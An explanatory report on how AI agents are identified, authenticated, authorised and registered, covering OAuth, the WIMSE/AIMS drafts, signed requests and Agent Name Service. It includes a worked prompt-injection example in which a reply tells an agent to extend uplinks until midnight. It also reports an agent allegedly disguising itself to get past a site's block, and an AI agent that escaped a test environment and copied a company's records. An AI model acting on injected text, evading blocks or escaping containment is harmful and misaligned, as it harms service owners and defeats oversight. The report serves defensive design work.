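# Identifying, discovering and authorising AI agents that use network services

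## What has to be settled before an agent's request is accepted

An AI agent is software that repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools or services until it has finished a task. When a service belongs to another organisation, that organisation needs to know which agent is calling, on whose authority, and what the agent may do. The agent needs some assurance that the service it found is genuine. Companies have established ways of settling these questions for employees who log in and for programs that exchange data on a schedule, and most proposals for agents reuse them. Some of these methods work well for agents but others do not, and most of the rules that would fill the gaps are still drafts.

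*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which an agent works. A user or another system gives the agent a request. The agent sends the model the context it has, which may include the request, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier calls. The model's output guides the choice of a tool or service, but the agent's own code makes the call and can hold the secrets the call requires. The result goes back to the model, and the loop repeats until the model or the agent's code ends it.

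Kasselman and colleagues classify the agent as a workload, which is a running piece of software that can have its own identity. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

### One agent, two requests

In an invented example, a repair company has 200 camera lines with a mobile operator. An employee tells the company's agent, in ordinary language, to get a steady picture from the camera at this afternoon's job and have the footage checked. The agent asks the operator for a stable video uplink on one of the 200 lines from 14:00 to 14:30, with a spending limit of 5 euros. The agent then sends the footage to an analysis agent run by another company. The uplink is a network service because the operator changes how its network carries the traffic. Footage analysis is an application service because it works on the content, however the data arrived.

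Before the agent can send the uplink request, it has to find the address where the operator takes reservations and learn what the service accepts, a step called discovery. If the agent takes the address from a stray message or a search result without checking it, it may send its request and any attached reusable secret to an impostor.

The operator then has to tell this agent apart from other callers. That requires identification, a name that belongs to the agent alone. If the agent logs in under the employee's account instead, the operator's records show the employee, and the company cannot lock out the agent without locking out the employee as well. The operator also needs authentication, a check that the caller is who it claims to be. Without it, anyone who knows the agent's name can reserve capacity at the repair company's expense.

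Authorisation comes last. It determines what the authenticated caller may do, such as whether this agent may reserve this line for this half hour at this price. Without this check, a genuine agent can book all 200 lines for the whole day.

The footage request goes through the same steps, but their relative importance differs. The repair company may never have dealt with the analysis company, so the agent may have no contract or earlier connection to help recognise it. A mistake is harder to undo because the repair company can cancel an uplink but cannot recall footage from a stranger's computer. The operator's approval of the uplink does not cover showing pictures of a customer's premises to a third party, so the agent needs separate permission for that.

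### Keys, certificates and domain names

Programs usually authenticate to each other with a pair of linked keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone. Software that holds the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits both the key and the message. Working out the private key from the public one is meant to be infeasible. The operator can therefore send the caller a fresh random number to sign, and if the signature is valid, conclude that the caller holds the private key. The private key stays with the caller throughout, whereas a password has to be sent to whoever checks it.

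A key pair does not show who owns it, so a trusted issuer signs a certificate, a record that ties the public key to a name until an expiry date. On the web the name is normally a domain name, the readable address that the internet's naming system translates into a numeric one. A browser that opens the operator's site checks that the certificate carries the right domain name and that the server holds the matching private key. This exchange uses the TLS protocol, which also encrypts the connection. Usually only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client presents one too. Kasselman and colleagues describe mutual TLS as the most common way for agents to authenticate while a connection is being set up.

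A valid certificate for a domain shows only that the server belongs to that domain. A fraudster can register a domain one letter away from the operator's and get a valid certificate for it, so the agent still needs the operator's correct domain name.

Many deployments skip key pairs and give the agent an API key, a fixed secret string that a program attaches to its calls. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of NIST, the US standards agency, point out in their August 2026 post *Back to the Future* that such a key does not prove identity, since any person or program that obtains it can make the same calls. They add that people often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

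### The four roles in OAuth

Keys identify the caller. For permission, most proposals for agents start from OAuth 2.0, the widely used standard for giving software limited access without sharing the user's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with sharing it. The outside program has to store the password, and it gets far more access than it needs, with no time limit. The user can cut off one program only by changing the password, which cuts off all the others too. A break-in at any one program exposes everything the password protects.

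OAuth separates the user from the software by means of four roles. Hardt's example is a person who wants a printing service to fetch photos from a photo-sharing site. In the uplink case the roles fall out like this:

- The user (Hardt's "resource owner") is the repair company, or an employee who may order on its behalf.
- The client is the agent.
- The authorisation server is the operator's system for checking requests for access and issuing access tokens.
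- The protected service (Hardt's "resource server") is the operator's reservation system.

The agent asks for permission, preferably by sending the employee to the authorisation server. The employee logs in there, without revealing the password to the agent, and approves the request. The agent then receives a grant representing the approval, presents it to the authorisation server and authenticates itself. If the grant and the authentication are both valid, the server issues an access token, a time-limited data object that specifies what its holder may do. The agent presents the token to the reservation system, which validates it and makes the reservation.

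A token has a lifetime and a scope, which is the set of actions, resources, amounts and times that the permission covers. The operator could issue a token that covers a single camera line and expires at 14:30. If it is a bearer token, it works for anyone who holds it, so a thief who copies it can use it until 14:30.

### Why methods made for people and fixed programs fit poorly

Company directories follow the working life of a person, who joins, changes jobs and leaves. Agents have no such career, and *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes the usual workaround, which is to give the agent a service account or a person's own login. With a person's login, every later record shows an action by that person, and nobody can tell afterwards which of the two did it. NIST reports that handing personal and company credentials to agents has quickly become common.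 (A credential is the data, usually backed by a secret key, with which an agent or person proves an identity.)

Asking a human to approve each step becomes a weaker safeguard as requests accumulate. An employee who has already approved forty uplinks will probably not read the next request. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns of rubber-stamping when people spend their time approving actions they did not start, and NIST compares the effect to attacks that flood someone's phone with login prompts until the person taps "allow".

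Accounts for programs suit agents better, since an agent is a program, but they assume that somebody knows in advance what the program will do. A billing job that reads one table and writes one file every night needs only that access. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) contrasts this with an agent that decides at run time to split its task among three sub-agents, each of which needs different access and may start more sub-agents. Whoever sets the permissions beforehand must either grant extra access in case the agent needs it or leave the agent unable to finish its task. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions.

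Many existing controls are also too coarse. A network gateway can let the agent reach the reservation system or keep it out, but the repair company cares about the details of the request, such as which line, how long and how many euros. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* makes the same point about payments, where permission to reach the payment system does not determine which payments the agent may make.

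The employee's request also has to be translated into limits that an authorisation server can enforce. The employee asked for "a steady picture from the camera at this afternoon's job", and a person or a program has to turn that into one line, 14:00 to 14:30 and 5 euros. Kasselman and colleagues expect this to happen in a planning step before the agent requests access, but they leave the method out of their draft's scope. This is a sizeable omission. If the agent's own model does the translating, the agent is in effect proposing its own limits, and the authorisation server may strictly enforce limits based on a misunderstanding of the request.

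Agents may also hire other agents, which makes it unclear what the service should identify. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports a discussion at a recent standards meeting about how OAuth client identifiers do not always distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it. Two repair companies, for example, might run the same agent product with different principals, camera lines and bills.

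Prompt injection, the difficulty with the least precedent in older systems, is text placed in material an agent reads that the model then follows as an instruction. A model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one run of text, and it does not reliably tell them apart. Suppose the analysis agent's reply contains an instruction to extend the uplink on every line until midnight. If the repair company's model follows it, the agent calls the operator with its own genuine credential.

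Kasselman and colleagues require that the model never have access to credentials, so that injected text cannot trick it into revealing them. This guards against theft but does less against misuse, because the agent's code still holds the key and makes the calls the model selects. In the midnight case, the token limits the damage. If it covers one line for half an hour, the operator refuses requests for other lines or after that time. Booth and colleagues therefore ask both how to prevent injection and how to contain its effects.

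Sources differ on how well existing standards suit agents. *AI Identity* (2026) contends that OAuth and two common login standards encode specific assumptions about human users that autonomous agents violate "by construction". *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) finds fixed permissions insufficient for software whose behaviour depends on context. Kasselman and colleagues, and NIST, treat existing standards as the foundation. These positions are closer than they sound, because the critics' complaint is mainly about what an agent may do once a service has recognised it, and much less about recognising it. *AI Identity* itself credits existing OpenID extensions with addressing two of the gaps it lists, and *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* builds on a workload identity system while calling such identity necessary but not sufficient.

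With every method of identifying agents, a valid identity shows who is calling, but not whether the request is wise or whether the principal wants it. Flanagan writes that knowing which software is making a request reveals "remarkably little" about whether to allow it. Authorisation helps, but it does not catch every mistake. If the agent misreads the task and reserves the uplink for the wrong camera, the operator has no reason to refuse as long as the agent may use that line and the price is under 5 euros. Identity is still useful when something goes wrong, because it helps to establish who was involved, with what authority, and who should bear the cost.

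### Who writes the rules, and what a draft is worth

Four bodies matter most here. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the internet's technical standards, including OAuth and TLS. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the IETF's OAuth group spent meetings in September 2026 on whether old assumptions still hold now that agents act with less human involvement. The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit, maintains standards for login and authorisation; South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues prepared the white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) for it. 3GPP writes the standards for mobile networks, which affect what the operator in the example can offer an agent. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, issues guidance and builds demonstrations. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports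 that NIST's concept paper by Booth and colleagues drew more than 600 formal responses. The proposed project concentrates on agents inside an enterprise and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later, so it would be little help to the analysis company, whose request comes from the agent of a firm it has never dealt with.

IETF documents look much alike at every stage, so it is easy to overrate them. Anyone can write an Internet-Draft, and IETF's *Internet-Drafts* warns that drafts "have no formal status". They expire after six months unless someone renews or replaces them. An individual draft's authors control its text until a working group adopts it. The group then takes control and usually gives the draft a new file name beginning "draft-ietf". *Handling of Internet-Drafts by IETF Working Groups* (Farrel and Crocker, 2014) describes this step as "Adoption, not approval", because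 the group has agreed only to work on the document, may change any of it, and may never publish it. A finished document is published as an RFC, and its text no longer changes. RFC Editor's *Tips for Reading RFCs* cautions that not every RFC is a standard. Some are Proposed Standards or, after wide use, Internet Standards, while others are only Informational.

OAuth 2.0 has been a standards-track RFC since 2012. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which proposes the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) model, was still an individual draft in July 2026. By 9 September, the IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted it and replaced it with a draft of its own. The July version's intended status was Informational. If that status is kept, AIMS would be published as advice on combining other standards, several of which are still drafts.

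## Giving an agent an identity and having it prove it

Before issuing an identity to the repair company's agent, somebody has to decide what that identity refers to. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) lists four candidates: the software, one running instance of it, the operator who runs it, and the principal. The identity could also refer to the language model.

The model is a poor basis for an agent's identity because many companies call the same model and an agent can switch models during a task. The AIMS draft also treats the model as one of the outside services to which the agent authenticates, so an agent named after its model would be named after one of its suppliers.

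If the mobile operator knows an agent's software version, it can refuse a release that turns out to have a security flaw. To know whom to bill, it needs the principal's name. A company may run a dozen agents under that name, so the operator also needs a way to tell them apart when one misbehaves.

Current practice is weakest at naming instances. According to McGuinness (2026), agent platforms that use OAuth today register a single client identifier and run many agents under it at once, one for each user session or task. A service that receives their tokens can identify only the platform. Suppose the repair company rents its agent from such a platform and the agent starts booking uplinks at random. The operator must either block the whole platform, including every other customer's agents, or accept the bookings. McGuinness adds that the shared identifier undermines auditing and incident response.

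*Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), written with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, proposes a remedy. The platform gives each hosted agent an opaque identifier that it never reassigns, and signs a statement naming only that agent. The mobile operator configures its authorisation server once to trust the platform. The server can then accept agents it has not dealt with before, and the operator's own policy determines what each may do. The proposal is still an individual draft and covers only agents that act on their own behalf.

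Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one identifier, which must stay the same for as long as the identity exists. The credential may also carry other attributes. This doesn't settle whether two copies of the same agent share an identifier, as copies of an ordinary service often do. The IETF's OAuth group discussed the same point in June, and the minutes (IETF, 2026) list an instance identifier separately from the class identifier. For the uplink, the operator probably needs both the company's name and the instance's, but other services may need less. Flanagan points out that a service can confirm that an agent is authorised to take an action without learning which person authorised it.

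### Is an agent just a workload?

The AIMS draft treats an agent as a workload, and most of the objections to the draft are to this premise. The IETF group that adopted it, Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), writes standards for programs that have to identify themselves to one another. At the June meeting recorded in the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Lombardo and the draft's co-authors argued that AI is software, that the field is not starting from scratch, and that people tend to invent new "AI" protocols anyway. *Assembly Required*, Lombardo's article for an association of identity professionals, says the field has "an assembly gap" rather than "a standards gap".

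Lombardo grants that agents carry different risks from ordinary services. An ordinary service has a fixed list of calls, while an agent picks its tools as it runs. An agent's task often spans several companies. Most instances run for seconds or minutes, so nobody can issue their credentials by hand. These are reasons to limit and watch agents more closely, but they do not change how a program proves its identity.

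Several participants disagreed at the group's July meeting, according to the IETF minutes. One opposed adopting the draft at that stage because it conflated definitions, and another asked for agents and workloads to be kept apart. A third did not believe all agents are workloads, and asked whether software that has only a client identifier and a secret would count as one. The chair, Justin Richer, had asked in June what it looks like "when your agent looks like a workload", and wanted the draft to avoid cases that do not fit.

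The objection is strongest for agents that run on people's own devices. Workload identity relies on a platform that can vouch for the programs running on it, and a company's servers can do that. For an agent on a technician's phone, the draft suggests letting the company's device-management software make the checks. This works for a company phone, but not for an agent on a private customer's laptop, which no organisation manages.

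Yaron Sheffer, who supported the work, complained in June that the text read like a "shopping list of standards". Sheffer could not tell whether WIMSE's methods can meet an agent's needs alone or whether OAuth has to supply critical pieces. In July Brian Campbell, a co-author, suggested a rough division in which OAuth would work at the outer boundary of an organisation and WIMSE within it. Under that division, the uplink request would reach the operator mainly as an OAuth request, and the agent would authenticate with its workload credential when it asks for the token.

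Some developers would rather start from decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials. A decentralised identifier leads to a small document that lists its owner's public keys, and the owner can create one without asking a company directory or a certificate issuer. A verifiable credential is a signed statement by an issuer about somebody or something, which the holder keeps and shows to whoever asks. The repair company's agent might carry one from the company, stating that it may order on the company's behalf, and another from a trade body, stating that the company is a licensed installer. W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026) record a presentation of one such scheme, Model Context Protocol Identity, which aims to cover identity, delegation and accountability together. (The same meeting banned bots from the group's mailing list.)

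This approach is most attractive when the parties do not know each other. The analysis company has no reason to know the repair company's internal identity system, so a portable statement from an issuer that both recognise would help. But a decentralised identifier by itself proves only control of a key, and anyone can create many of them quickly, so the analysis company still has to decide whose statements to believe. Workload identity has the same problem when a request comes from an unfamiliar organisation.

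The workload approach does not rule out a separate identity for each agent either. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), an individual draft dated February, aims to establish independent identities for agents using WIMSE's methods.

Workload identity is ahead in deployment. Lombardo reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now let a customer's program log in with a token from the customer's own identity system instead of a fixed API key. This only partly supports Lombardo's view that the AIMS model is arriving in real systems, because those customers already have accounts with these companies, and Richer noted in July that the three implementations differ. Workload identity looks like the safer choice for the operator and the repair company, which have a contract. Neither approach has much of a track record between strangers yet.

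### The layers of AIMS

AIMS is a list of functions that an organisation needs, whether one product performs them or several do. Kasselman and colleagues stack them so that each depends on those below. In the July text, from which the working group started, the stack runs from the bottom up as follows:

1. The identifier is the agent's unique name.
2. The credential ties that name to a cryptographic key.
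3. Provisioning delivers the credential to the running agent and renews it.
4. Authentication is the agent's proof to a service that it holds the key.
5. Authorisation decides what the agent may do, mostly by means of OAuth.
6. Monitoring records what happens and can lead to reduced access.

Policy and compliance apply to all six layers. Policy is the set of rules for each layer, and compliance is how well the system measures up to those rules. The paper names no standard for either, because organisations differ too much in what they already have.

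If the wrong program is given the camera agent's credential during provisioning, it will authenticate successfully, receive the camera agent's permissions and appear in the records under the camera agent's name. The mistake will probably go undetected until somebody notices odd behaviour, because the later steps all rely on that credential.

### Identifiers and credentials

A WIMSE identifier is a text string formatted like a web address. It names a workload within a trust domain, which is the set of systems that rely on the same issuer of identities. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an older open-source project that many companies already run, uses a form of this identifier. A SPIFFE identifier for the repair company's agent could be `spiffe://repair.example/agent/field-video`, where `repair.example` is the trust domain and `/agent/field-video` is a path that the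 company chooses.

Anyone can type that string into a message, so the agent also needs a credential that binds it to a key. WIMSE defines two such credentials, the Workload Identity Certificate and the Workload Identity Token. The certificate is the kind TLS uses, with the workload's identifier in it. The token holds the same binding in a block of text that can be sent inside a request. The issuer puts the agent's identifier, its public key and an expiry time into the token, then signs it. Someone who steals a copy of the token can do little with it unless they also have the matching private key.

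SPIFFE has counterparts to both, plus a third format called a JWT-SVID, a bearer token that contains no key. Kasselman and colleagues include it among the options even though they reject fixed API keys, partly because those are bearer secrets. A thief can use either one, but a stolen JWT-SVID might work for only a few minutes, while an API key works until somebody notices the theft and changes it.

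The draft requires every credential to have an expiry time and recommends short lifetimes. It also advises keeping private keys in protected hardware where a machine has it, but does not require this. If an older system accepts none of these formats, the agent can exchange its main credential for one that the system accepts.

The operator can verify the repair company's token only if it has the public key of the company's issuer, and WIMSE's architecture doesn't specify how one trust domain finds another's keys. According to the IETF minutes, Arndt Schwenkschuster and Yaroslav Rosomakho proposed in July that each domain publish a metadata document, as OAuth servers already do. The working group had not adopted the proposal at that point, so two companies that want to accept each other's tokens have to arrange to exchange keys.

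### What the issuer checks first

An agent that has just started has no credential to prove its identity when it requests one. A starter password would itself have to be stored and protected. SPIRE, SPIFFE's reference software, avoids this by running a trusted helper program on each machine. The agent contacts the helper locally and presents no secret. The helper queries the operating system or the container platform to find out which program is calling, under which account, and from which software image. If the answers match an entry that an administrator made earlier, the agent receives the identity in that entry and a fresh key.

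Kasselman and colleagues call such checks posture assessment and leave the choice of evidence to each organisation. It may include a signed report from the machine's hardware, a measurement showing that nobody has altered the software, the software's origin, its configuration, or just a statement by the operator. The issuer can use the results to decide whether to give the agent a credential, under which name and for how long. A cautious issuer might want several kinds of evidence before it identifies an agent that can spend money.

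The checks run again at each renewal. An agent with a ten-minute credential that fails a check loses its identity within ten minutes, even if nobody cancels it. However, the listed signals describe only the machine and the program, not the text the model has read, so an agent acting on an injected instruction can still renew its credential.

A service may want to see the evidence for itself. Tirumal Reddy and Nathanael Ritz propose sending it in two extra HTTP headers, because evidence tied to a TLS connection stops at the first proxy. When they presented this in July, one participant objected that the evidence has to be connected to the session and pointed to a known vulnerability of that kind. The presenter answered that a unique number binds the evidence to the request. Another participant thought the combination of platform evidence and keys was very complex.

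The draft's rule that the model must never have access to credentials also affects how developers build the agent. The model produces a plain proposal, such as a reservation for line 117 from 14:00 to 14:30 at no more than 5 euros. The agent's code turns this into a signed request, so the key stays out of the text that the model reads. But many agents also have tools for reading files or running commands, and those tools can reach a key in an ordinary file. A developer who follows the rule will keep the key in protected hardware or in a separate signing program that the tools cannot read.

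### Three ways to prove possession of a key

In mutual TLS, the agent proves its identity while the connection is being set up. Both sides contribute fresh random values, and the agent signs a digest of the setup exchange with the private key for its certificate. Someone who records the exchange cannot reuse it, because the next connection will have different random values. The requests that follow are encrypted with keys from that exchange but are not individually signed. The operator therefore has a log entry about the order but no signed order to show anyone else.

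Large services usually put a proxy or load balancer in front of their systems. It decrypts the agent's traffic and opens a second connection to the reservation system, which then receives the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's. The proxy can add a header with the agent's name, but the reservation system has to trust the proxy, and the operator has to make sure that nobody else can insert that header.

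The other two methods put the proof into the request, so it survives the proxy. A WIMSE proof token is a small signed statement that accompanies the identity token. Kasselman and colleagues list its main contents: the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a digest of the identity token. The proof token can also include digests of other tokens, which ties the proof to a particular permission. It also works outside HTTP, for instance in message queues. The listed contents do not include a digest of the request's body, so with those alone, a compromised proxy could change 5 euros to 500 without invalidating the proof token.

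HTTP message signatures close that gap for web requests. The agent signs selected parts of the request, including the method, the path, a digest of the body and the identity token.

| | What the private key signs | After a proxy ends the TLS connection | What prevents replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS | A digest of the connection setup | The service sees the proxy's identity | Fresh random values in each setup |
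| WIMSE proof token | Recipient, expiry, unique number, digests of tokens | The proof still reaches the service | Short life, named recipient, unique number |
| HTTP message signature | Method, path, body digest, identity token, signature parameters | The proof still reaches the service, and changes to signed parts show | Short life, named recipient, nonce |

Unlike mutual TLS, a signed request does not tie the agent's proof of identity to the connection, so someone who obtains a copy of the request can try to send it again. The safeguards in the last column work only if the receiver applies them. The receiver has to store each request's unique number until the request expires, and if it runs several servers, they all have to share that record.

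Mutual TLS suits direct connections inside one organisation or between two that have a standing arrangement. A message signature is better for the uplink order, which spends money and probably passes through a proxy. The two also work well together, and Kasselman and colleagues note that many deployments use both levels.

The general standard for HTTP message signatures is finished, but WIMSE's rules for using it are not. Slides from the IETF meeting in July show the credentials draft in last call, the group's final round of comments. The drafts on proof tokens, HTTP signatures and mutual TLS were at an earlier stage. Participants had not yet decided whether workload certificates should contain a domain name.

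### The repair agent's signed request

The example below assumes that the operator accepts the repair company's identity tokens directly. Parentheses stand for long strings of encoded data. The name of the `aud` parameter and the fields in the body are invented.

```
POST /uplink-reservations HTTP/1.1
Host: reserve.operator.example
Content-Type: application/json
Content-Digest: sha-256=:(digest of the body):
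Workload-Identity-Token: (token for spiffe://repair.example/agent/field-video)
Signature-Input: wimse=("@method" "@request-target"
    "content-digest" "workload-identity-token");
    created=1796646600;expires=1796646660;
    nonce="k7Qd93xT";aud="reserve.operator.example"
Signature: wimse=:(signature over the parts listed above):

{"line": "camera-117",
 "start": "2026-12-07T14:00+01:00",
 "end": "2026-12-07T14:30+01:00",
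 "max_price_eur": 5}
```

The operator first confirms that the repair company's issuer signed the identity token and that the token has not expired, then takes the agent's name and public key from it. Next, the operator assembles the parts listed under `Signature-Input` exactly as the agent did and tests the signature with that public key. A valid signature shows that the sender holds the private key and that nobody has altered the listed parts.

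The signature covers the digest of the body, not the body itself, so the operator has to recompute the digest from the body it received and compare it with the signed one. If someone has changed 5 euros to 500, the two digests differ. A server that skips this check would accept the altered order because the signature is still valid.

The next checks guard against replay. The two times, given in seconds, are a minute apart, so a copy of the request is useless after 13:31 local time. The nonce, a value the agent uses only once, lets the operator detect a copy sent within that minute. The audience parameter names the operator's system, which stops a dishonest recipient from passing the order on elsewhere. This parameter matters because the signed path, `/uplink-reservations`, does not include the host name. According to the IETF minutes, the audience moved from a header into the signature's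 own parameters so that it survives proxies that rewrite the request's address.

None of this prevents the agent itself from booking twice. If the connection drops before the answer arrives, the agent's code may sign the same order again with a new nonce, which looks like a second order to the operator. An order number in the body would solve that.

The operator's response also needs protection, because an attacker could take a genuine signed confirmation for one order and return it in reply to another. In the July version, the operator ties its response to the request by copying the request's nonce into the response signature. Response signatures are optional, however. A participant who asked whether an attacker could strip one off was told that this depends on how each deployment configures the feature. The repair company should therefore set its agent to reject unsigned confirmations.

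The signature does not give the agent permission to place the order, so a real request would usually carry an access token as well.

### NIST's questions and tenets

NIST has been asking many of the same questions as WIMSE. Booth and colleagues published their concept paper on 5 February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. Besides questions about access, they ask which metadata an agent's identity needs, whether an identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or an organisation. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the standards under consideration for the project include OAuth, SPIFFE, MCP (the common protocol through which agents call tools) and NIST's own guidelines on digital identity.

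SpruceID (2026), a company that sells digital credentials, answered that agents should authenticate cryptographically and that the organisation owning an agent should manage its keys centrally. It also suggested adapting NIST's assurance levels, which grade how strongly a human login resists attack, into a scale for agents. This would let the mobile operator require a hardware-protected key for orders above some price and accept weaker authentication for a status query. SpruceID also proposed a lasting identity that belongs to an organisation, with permissions that expire with each task. This seems the most workable answer to whether identity should be fixed or temporary, because records are hard to follow when names change with every job.

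Companies made similar requests in a separate round of comments to NIST on securing agents. Technology Policy Institute (2026) found that a large group, including Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson, wanted agents to have their own unique, verifiable identities. It also found agreement that NIST's existing identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Most of the companies it names sell identity or security products, so they have a commercial interest in every agent having a managed identity.

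On 27 October NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), by Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy. It is the second post in NIST's blog series on agent identity, and its title shares the term "agent identity management system" with the AIMS draft. As a blog post, it has less standing than NIST's formal guidelines, and no company has to follow it.

### Agents on ordinary websites

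The operator and the repair company have a contract, but most websites that agents visit have none with the agent's owner. Until recently, these sites could only guess who was calling. A program usually identifies itself in a header called the user agent, plain text that anyone can copy. Sites also keep lists of known network addresses, but the addresses change, and many customers of a cloud provider may share them.

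Web Bot Auth lets a website identify an agent by a signature instead of guessing. The organisation that runs the agent publishes its public keys at a fixed location on its domain. The agent signs each request with an HTTP message signature and adds a header that gives the domain. The website, or the company that filters traffic for it, fetches the keys and checks the signature. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests this way in 2025, and Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, can verify these signatures.

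Web Bot Auth uses the same underlying method as the uplink example, but here the name refers to the organisation that runs the agent. The signature does not identify the customer the agent is serving. This protects the customer's privacy but makes it harder for a site to stop one abusive user. The basic signature also covers less than WIMSE's. It must include the site's host name, but the path and the body are optional, so it suits reading pages better than placing orders.

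An IETF working group was still working on Web Bot Auth in July 2026. Sheffer told the WIMSE meeting that month that WIMSE's signature draft was not aligned with Web Bot Auth. Both groups need to work out how a receiver finds the keys of an organisation it does not know. If they solve this differently, the repair company's agent may need one kind of signature for the operator and another for the public web.

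A signature helps only if the agent's owner wants to be recognised. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in a California federal court in November 2025 over the shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. Amazon alleged that the agent entered customers' accounts while posing as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that Perplexity worked around a technical block. Perplexity answered that the agent acts for the customer with the customer's permission, so it has the same right to be there as the customer.

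In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary order requiring Perplexity to keep its agent out of password-protected accounts. The judge found it likely that the agent had the customer's permission but lacked Amazon's, and that it needed Amazon's. An appeals court paused the order later that month. A preliminary order is based on a prediction of who will win, so it does not settle whether a customer's consent is enough.

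Better identification would not have ended this dispute, and it might have made Perplexity's position worse, because a site can use a single rule to block an agent that identifies itself. Flanagan sees a commercial motive for blocking, since an agent that compares prices and buys without looking at advertisements threatens some sites' income. But Flanagan also sees a reason for agents to identify themselves, since a site that recognises an agent can offer it a faster way to exchange information and complete a purchase. Owners will probably sign their agents' requests where sites offer this, and have less reason to where sites mostly block the agents they recognise. The repair company has little to lose by signing, because the mobile operator earns money from every uplink it sells.

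## Entering an agent in a registry

The mobile operator can tell from a signed request which name and key were used to place the order. If the agent later misbehaves, the operator also needs to know whom to contact, whether this is the version it approved last month, and whether the owner has retired the agent. A certificate holds little of this information, and its contents stay fixed until it expires. A registry is a maintained list of agents or services, with rules for who may add and change records. Its records can change while the agent's credential stays the same.

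CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* describes a case in which a company could not trace an AI agent to its owner. On 30 October 2026 an AI security agent that had got out of a researcher's test environment copied a large batch of records from a sales tool that WorkOS, a maker of login software, uses internally. WorkOS learned who owned the agent only when the researcher read the company's first notice and wrote in. A registry would not have identified the agent, because it carried no credential. A registry would have let WorkOS turn away every agent without a record, but at present that would probably shut out most legitimate agents too.

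### What a record contains

The footage-analysis agent needs a record more than the repair company's agent does, because strangers have to decide whether to send it pictures. An invented record for it could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | `footage.analysis.example` | The registry checked that the applicant controls it |
| Keys | Digests of two certificates | The registry obtained or checked both certificates |
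| Status | Active, registered 1 December 2026, expires 1 July 2027 | The registry sets it |
| Version | 2.3.1 | The owner declares it |
| Operator | Analysis Ltd, with its legal entity identifier (a standard code for companies) | The owner declares it, unless the registry checks the company separately |
| Address | `https://footage.analysis.example/a2a` | The owner declares it |
| Skills | Finds damage in video and returns a written report | The owner declares them |
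| Login method | Mutual TLS | The owner declares it, and the first connection tests it |
| Data handling | Deletes footage after 24 hours | The owner declares it |
| Security audit | Version 2.2.0, September 2026 | An outside auditor vouches for it |

The registry has checked only the first three rows. The repair company probably cares most about whether the agent finds damage reliably and deletes the footage, but the company has only the owner's claims on both points. If a registry displays all ten rows alike, callers may assume that it has checked them all.

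Much of the declared information comes from an agent card, a machine-readable description of an agent's address, skills and accepted authentication methods. In A2A, a protocol for agents to exchange tasks and messages, the card is a file on the owner's website. The card also lists the agent's name, version and provider, and the formats it accepts and returns. The owner can sign the card to show where it came from, but a signature doesn't show that the contents are true.

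Some registries add outside evidence. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) proposes an optional "Trust Card" that extends the ordinary card with links to documents such as audit reports. The sample card lists a security audit from a named auditor and a software component inventory whose issuer is "self". Because an owner can list its own statements, a caller has to check who issued each document.

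### Registering with Agent Name Service version 2

Agent Name Service (ANS) ties each agent to a domain name. The April 2026 draft by Courtney and colleagues was an individual submission to the IETF and expired on 15 October. On 10 November the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, took on ANS, which has a specification in seven documents. The foundation's announcement describes the specification as "now formalized", but the project's site, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, still calls the documents drafts under active development. Details of the April procedure may therefore change.

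In that procedure, the analysis company would register its agent as follows:

1. The company creates a key pair and applies to a registration authority, the body that checks and accepts entries. The application contains the host name, a version number, a display name, at least one service address and a request for an identity certificate.
2. The authority tests control of the domain through ACME, the protocol by which many websites already obtain certificates. It sends the company a fresh random token. The company publishes a value derived from the token, either in a DNS record under the agent's host name or in a file on its web server, and the authority looks for it there.
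3. The authority fetches the agent's description files and compares their digests with the application. Where applicable, a separate process checks the organisation's identity.
4. The authority obtains the identity certificate and a server certificate. The company can also bring a server certificate it already has.
5. The authority signs a record of the registration and submits it to a transparency log, a public list to which the operator can only add. Nobody can amend the entry after this.
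6. The authority returns the certificates and the text of several DNS records, which the company publishes. One tells callers which protocol the agent uses and where its card is, and another points to the log entry.

The draft is unclear about the order of the last two steps. Its activation sequence has the company publish the DNS records both before and after the log entry, while its table of states has the authority verify those records before the agent becomes active. If the log entry comes first, the log could permanently list DNS records that the company never published.

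During step 3 the authority also checks for DNSSEC, which uses signatures to protect DNS answers against forgery. If DNSSEC is missing, the authority warns the company but does not refuse the application. This leniency is probably unavoidable, because DNSSEC adoption is concentrated among hosting providers that switch it on by default, according to a study of 257 million domains reported in CircleID's *How DNS Hosting Defaults Shape DNSSEC Adoption*.

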